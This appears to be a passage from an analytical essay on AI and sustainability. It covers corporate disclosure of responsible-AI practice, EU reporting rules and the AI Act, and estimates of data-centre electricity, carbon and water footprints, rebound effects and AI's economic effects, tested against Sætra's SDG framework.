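Alphinity, an Australian investment manager, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, carried out a larger study of company practice, *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (2024). They interviewed 28 listed companies, 60% of them Australian, and studied another 25 from documents. Of the companies interviewed, 40% had an internal policy on responsible AI, but only 10% had made theirs public. All 25 companies in the document study had recently announced an AI initiative, but only 52% highlighted AI as a key opportunity in their recent annual reports.

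These results suggest that Microsoft's gaps weren't unusual, and that public reports leave out good practice as well as bad. Some companies were doing more to manage AI than they disclosed, while others had published frameworks but showed little sign of using them. The actual situation may be worse, because 34% of invited companies declined an interview, some because their own use of AI was at an early stage.

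The interviews also included a real example of the conflict in the SDG 8 table. Some companies had tried cameras and wearable sensors to keep workers safe, and the workers worried about surveillance. None of the companies raised human rights or modern slavery as a concern about AI. Many said AI would support workers rather than replace them, but they would have had reason to say so even if it weren't true.

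Alphinity and CSIRO offer investors a three-step method that draws on Australia's eight AI ethics principles and leaves out the SDGs. An investor first checks whether a company uses AI in any of 27 important ways, which the team rated by regulatory risk, social and environmental effects, and whether the consequences could spread through an industry or the whole economy. The investor then scores the company on ten indicators of governance, such as having a public AI policy and at least one director with strong technology experience. For companies that still look risky, the method provides 42 more detailed questions.

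This is easier to use than Sætra's tables, because an investor can check whether a policy exists. But the ten indicators measure how well AI is managed, so a company could score ten out of ten while its products made inequality worse. The first step does cover effects on society, though it rates types of use rather than what a particular company's system has done.

The difference helps to explain why Alphinity and CSIRO call Microsoft's disclosure of its responsible AI standards best in class. They looked at Microsoft several years after the reports Sætra read, and praised it for showing how it puts its standards into practice. Sætra wanted to know what harm Microsoft's products might do, and a company can be very open about its procedures without disclosing those harms.

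### What AI companies must disclose in 2026

In 2021 Sætra wrote that regulators' demands for honest data were growing stronger by the day. The European Union has since extended its reporting rules and then cut them back. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires large companies to publish their environmental and social impacts and risks. In February 2026, the EU limited the requirement to companies with both more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, according to the law firm Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). The consultancy Nexio Projects estimates in *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026) that the change released roughly 80% of the companies previously covered. For large companies new to the rules, the first reports are due in 2028 and will cover 2027.

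Companies based outside the EU are covered only if they have more than €450 million of turnover inside it, among other conditions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). The largest American AI companies presumably meet the turnover condition. The employee threshold suits AI poorly because a small staff can run an enormous amount of computing. A European AI company with 900 employees and €2 billion in turnover would be exempt, however much electricity it used.

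The EU also dropped its plan for sector-specific standards and gave companies more rights to withhold information, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Sector standards would have been the closest legal match to Sætra's second tier. The European Commission adopted simpler general standards in July 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026).

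An outside reviewer must still check each report, but only to a "limited assurance" standard, which is less demanding than a full audit. The EU has dropped its option to require a stricter check later. In November 2026 the Commission was still consulting on how reviewers should do these checks (*Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

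The EU's AI Act comes closer to what Sætra asked for in December 2023, but covers only part of it. Thomas Le Goff's *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI* (2026) explains that developers of high-risk and general-purpose AI must document the computing resources they use to develop a system. These rules largely miss the energy consumed when people use the system, which is often a significant share of the total. Developers also don't necessarily have to publish what they document. Le Goff cites Sætra's 2021 paper for the hope that reporting will push AI companies towards cleaner practices, but he thinks the general reporting rules are too disconnected from AI's particular effects to achieve much.

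Le Goff finds that very few companies voluntarily disclose the full environmental impact of their products, and that most oppose regulation. He names two early exceptions, the French company Mistral and Google, which have published environmental assessments of their AI models, and he takes them as proof that public pressure works. The assessments show that companies can produce such figures, as Sætra had said of Azure, but none of the rules Le Goff describes would require either company to publish them again for its next model.

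## What measurements since 2021 show about AI's wider effects

Few companies publish how much energy their AI uses, so worldwide figures are estimates. Researchers have now made several, which can be used to check Sætra's 2021 grouping of the goals. He put water (SDG 6) and energy (SDG 7) among the goals that AI barely affects, and dealt with AI's emissions under climate (SDG 13).

### Electricity, estimated from server shipments

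The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy policy, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. That was 17% more than in 2024 and about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Consumption in AI-focused centres rose by 50%. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

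These totals are estimates rather than meter readings. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) explains that the agency's model starts from the number of servers shipped to data centres. Company figures cover much less. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of that year's total of 415 TWh, and the IEA had to estimate Amazon's share from its water use. The IEA had no 2025 figures from any of the four.

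The United Nations University report *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) gives 448 TWh for 2025. The two estimates differ by 37 TWh, roughly what Nigeria uses in a year.

AI's share is even less certain. Aczel and colleagues put it at a little over 20%, or 93 TWh. The IEA expects AI-focused centres to more than triple their consumption to about 465 TWh by 2030, which implies about 150 TWh in 2025. The estimates differ partly because the UN team counts AI work, while the IEA counts all activity in buildings with many AI chips. Alex de Vries, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, had already complained in Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030* that the IEA's 2025 report was "a bit vague when it comes to AI specifically".

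### From electricity to carbon and water

Aczel and colleagues estimate that the electricity data centres used in 2025 had a carbon footprint of 189 million tonnes and a water footprint of 4.5 trillion litres. They multiplied the electricity by world averages of about 0.42 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent and ten litres of water per kilowatt-hour. The water estimate therefore depends only on how much electricity data centres use, and they account for 1.5% of the water used in generating electricity because they use 1.5% of the electricity.

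The totals depend on where the data centres are. By the UN team's figures, nearly half are in the United States, where generating electricity uses at least 43% less water than the world average and emits 18% less carbon. If the US centres also use half the electricity, and centres elsewhere run on average power, the totals fall to about 3.5 trillion litres and 172 million tonnes. The IEA's *AI and climate change*, from 2025, gives a similar carbon figure of about 180 million tonnes, excluding backup generators, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. The agency now projects around 350 million tonnes in 2035.

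Neither carbon figure includes emissions from mining or from making and disposing of the chips. Aczel and colleagues mention up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, but don't convert it into emissions.

The 4.5 trillion litres also leave out the far smaller amount of water that data centres use for cooling on site. Microsoft reported using 1.7 billion gallons (about 6.4 billion litres) worldwide in 2022, less than a 700th of the UN total. But people living near a data centre may care more about cooling water, because it often comes from their own supply. In 2021, a year of severe drought, Microsoft's complex at Hollands Kroon in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million.

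Cutting computing's carbon emissions can increase its water footprint. Brazil gets most of its electricity from dams, so moving one TWh of computing there from a grid with world-average footprints would cut emissions by 77%, from about 420,000 tonnes to 97,000, but almost triple the water footprint, from ten billion litres to 29 billion. A company that reported only on SDG 13 would show the fall in emissions and omit the rise in its water footprint.

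It's doubtful, though, that the move would increase Brazil's water use by 29 billion litres. Much of a dam's water footprint is evaporation from the reservoir, which continues with or without a new data centre. An average footprint shares out the water a country's power system already uses, so it doesn't measure how much more the next data centre will take.

### Do energy and water still belong in the bottom group?

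Sætra's placing of SDG 7 looks out of date. Data centres use 1.5% of the world's electricity, but they are spread unevenly, and the IEA finds that they can take 20–30% in the regions where they cluster. In Ireland they took 21% of metered electricity in 2023, more than all urban households, according to UNRIC's press release *UN Scientists* (2026). The grid operator has stopped approving new connections around Dublin until 2028. In Sætra's terms, this is a large meso effect.

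He has a reasonable defence, because these figures cover everything data centres do, including video streaming and online shopping, and Ireland's share had been rising from 5% in 2015, well before ChatGPT. His condition that AI must be a main cause would rule out much of this electricity use. Even in 2025, the UN team's figure of 93 TWh for AI was only about 0.3% of the world's electricity. But the IEA's projections imply that AI-focused centres will account for about two-thirds of the growth in data-centre electricity use up to 2030, so it's hard to deny that AI is a main cause of that growth.

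SDG 7 calls for affordable, reliable and sustainable energy for everyone, and AI affects each part differently. On access, Aczel and colleagues point out that the electricity data centres used in 2025 could have supplied every home in Sub-Saharan Africa for 2.6 years. This shows the scale of data centres' consumption, but a power station in Virginia can't supply homes in Lagos, and shutting down the servers wouldn't connect anyone there to a grid.

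Data centres could affect access through the market for equipment. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the IEA reports that a new one could take around five years to arrive. Transformers take two to three years. Data centres account for only part of this demand, but they may make a utility in a poor country wait longer or pay more. This would be the sort of indirect effect Sætra's theory is meant to identify. Finding out whether it has happened would require data on who ordered the equipment, who got it and at what price.

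Data centres could raise or lower electricity prices. A data centre that draws steady power from a grid with spare capacity helps to cover the grid's fixed costs, which can lower everyone's bills. On a grid with little spare capacity, it can force the utility to build new power stations and lines, and bills may rise. The IEA thinks the result depends a lot on how regulators share out the costs.

The evidence on sustainability gives some support to Robbins and van Wynsberghe's comparison with coal. US developers who can't get a grid connection quickly are planning their own gas plants, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of them worldwide by 2030. About a fifth of the US projects have begun clearing land or building. A company that has paid for a gas plant has good reason to keep burning gas. In Virginia, the coal-fired Clover Power Station will now stay open until 2045. Aczel and colleagues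 link the delay to demand from data centres, but the timing alone doesn't show that the plant would otherwise have closed.

SDG 7 would now fit better beside SDG 13, in the group where AI has varied direct effects. Sætra's low placing of SDG 6 holds up better, at least for the world as a whole. The local cases are worrying but prove less than they seem to. Aczel and colleagues show a satellite image of a shrunken reservoir in Querétaro, where Mexico's data centres cluster, but drought shrank the reservoir and nobody has said how much of the loss was due to data centres. The press release also mentions that plans for a water-intensive data centre in Uruguay coincided with the 2023 drought that made Montevideo's tap water unsafe to drink. The centre hadn't been built, so it didn't contribute to the shortage, but the drought is a good reason to ask whether Uruguay could spare water for one.

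### Rebound effects

The IEA says the energy needed for a single AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Google reported a 33-fold drop for prompts to its Gemini model in the 12 months to May 2025. Total energy consumption has still risen. One possible reason is a rebound effect, in which people do a task more often when it becomes cheaper, and the extra use cancels some or all of the saving.

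If an office runs 100 AI tasks a day at two watt-hours each, it uses 200 watt-hours a day. If a new model halves the energy per task and the staff respond by running 300 tasks a day, the office uses 300 watt-hours, 50% more than before. Economists call this Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that England burned more coal as it used coal more efficiently.

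But suppose the staff were going to run 250 tasks anyway, because the software had become more useful. With the old model they would have used 500 watt-hours. With the new one they use 300, so efficiency has saved 200 watt-hours even though the office uses more than before. The rebound is only the 50 tasks beyond those 250. The totals alone, 200 watt-hours before and 300 after, don't show which of the two cases happened.

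The global figures also show only that efficiency and use rose together, not that one caused the other. Over about a year, the leading AI providers reported three times as many active users and five times the revenue, while AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity. That fits a rebound, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people use AI more because it can do more. The IEA thinks both are happening. To test for a causal link, a researcher could compare customers whose prices fell with similar customers whose prices didn't.

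AI is also now used for tasks, such as generating video or having an agent carry out a long job, that can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer. The IEA calculates that ten billion text queries a day, at a generous one watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. Training, video, agents and business uses must account for most of the capacity that companies want to build, but the companies that publish energy per query haven't said how they will divide that capacity among these uses. Judging AI's energy use by one chatbot question is therefore a good example of what Sætra calls isolationist analysis.

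In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) argue that we can't rely on efficiency alone to reduce AI's environmental harm. They think asking whether AI is net positive or negative for the climate is inadequate, because the answer depends on business incentives, policy and social habits. Their view is very close to Sætra's, and like him they want researchers to combine life-cycle assessment with social and economic analysis.

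Luccioni and colleagues' data on direct effects are fairly solid. They cite Google's report that its emissions had risen by 48% since 2019, which Google attributed mainly to data centres. They are more cautious about rebound, calling it "highly plausible" that efficiency will increase AI's total use of resources. They also discuss the dot-com boom of the early 2000s, when forecasters predicted a huge rise in energy use. It never came, partly because data centres became more efficient, which the forecasters hadn't allowed for. Luccioni and colleagues say AI won't necessarily follow the same path. But the precedent shows that Jevons' paradox isn't inevitable in computing.

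### Can savings elsewhere justify AI's emissions?

Sætra said in 2023 that small AI-driven cuts in large sectors could justify sizable emissions from AI itself. Data centres emit about 180 million of the 35,000 million tonnes that come from burning fuel, so cutting the rest by roughly half a percent would offset the emissions of all data centres, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

The IEA's 2025 analysis suggests that much bigger cuts are possible. If industries widely adopted existing AI applications, they could avoid 1,400 million tonnes of emissions in 2035, four times the agency's central projection for data centre emissions that year. For example, AI can help oil and gas companies find methane leaks, and it can save about 10% of a building's energy by controlling heating and cooling better.

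This is only a scenario, and the IEA warns that there is "no momentum" to ensure that it happens. Companies often lack the data, equipment or skills. Rebounds could also occur here, for example if driverless cars draw passengers away from public transport. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any breakthrough discoveries AI might help to make, which Sætra would expect to matter most because he regards innovation as AI's most important contribution.

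Comparing AI's total savings with its total emissions isn't enough to show that the savings "justify" the emissions, to use Sætra's word. The emissions are already happening, while the savings may never come. The two also tend to come from different kinds of AI. By the UN team's estimates, one short video can take as much electricity as 200,000 spam-filter decisions. A society could keep the leak detectors and make fewer videos, so the detectors' savings would justify the videos' emissions only if the detectors couldn't survive without the rest of the industry. Sætra could point out that both depend on the same companies and chips, but nobody has shown that the useful programs need the rest of the industry to survive.

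Some AI also increases emissions outside the data centre. Luccioni and colleagues describe a Microsoft deal to help ExxonMobil produce up to 50,000 more barrels of oil a day in Texas and New Mexico. A group of Microsoft employees estimated that the extra emissions could reach 640% of the company's carbon removal target for the year. Microsoft didn't include them in its carbon accounts. The net increase would be smaller if the oil displaced production elsewhere, but it is still wrong to leave these emissions out altogether.

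### Economic growth, ownership and jobs

The IEA has also modelled an indirect effect of the kind Sætra describes, in which AI raises economic growth and growth raises energy use. It estimates that this could increase world energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%, depending on how widely people adopt AI. It also estimates that AI applications could save 13 exajoules by then, about 3% of final energy consumption. The two percentages have slightly different bases, but they are close enough that growth could cancel most or all of the savings.

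For comparison, the 950 TWh that data centres may use in 2030 is about 3.4 exajoules. The indirect effects, good and bad, could each be larger than the electricity use that gets most of the attention. This supports Sætra's method, although it relies on a model rather than observed changes in energy use. The IEA also concludes that energy policy and energy technology will matter much more than any extra growth from AI, which Sætra would probably welcome because it leaves a lot for politics to decide.

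In the model, most of the extra growth is in rich countries and in knowledge-based services, though poorer countries gain too. Sætra likewise expected AI to widen the gap between countries. But the IEA based its analysis on the productivity AI might add task by task, and rich countries have more office work of the kind AI can do. The result shows what to expect if that pattern holds, and does not cover how each country will divide the gains among its people.

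There is firmer evidence, which doesn't depend on forecasts, for Sætra's premise that a few companies and countries control the resources AI needs. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion of capital in 2025, and the IEA notes that they now invest more than the whole world does in producing oil and gas. Aczel and colleagues report that only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI, and that the United States and China have over 90% of the capacity.

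These measurements don't show who benefits, however, because a hospital in Kenya can use a model that runs in Virginia. Aczel and colleagues argue that developers who rent computing power abroad still face higher costs, slower responses and dependence on foreign platforms. That is plausible, but measuring the disadvantage would mean comparing what similar users pay and achieve in countries with and without their own AI centres.

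The evidence on jobs in the UN report is weaker. Aczel and colleagues report that 40% of employers expect to reduce their workforce where AI can automate tasks, but those employers may change their minds or hire people for other work. Even if employment in an occupation fell after AI arrived, AI might not be the cause, since wages, demand and outsourcing change too. A better study would follow similar firms that did and didn't adopt AI. It would also have to record wages and profits, because Sætra worries, in relation to SDG 10, that the owners will keep most of the gains even where nobody loses a job.
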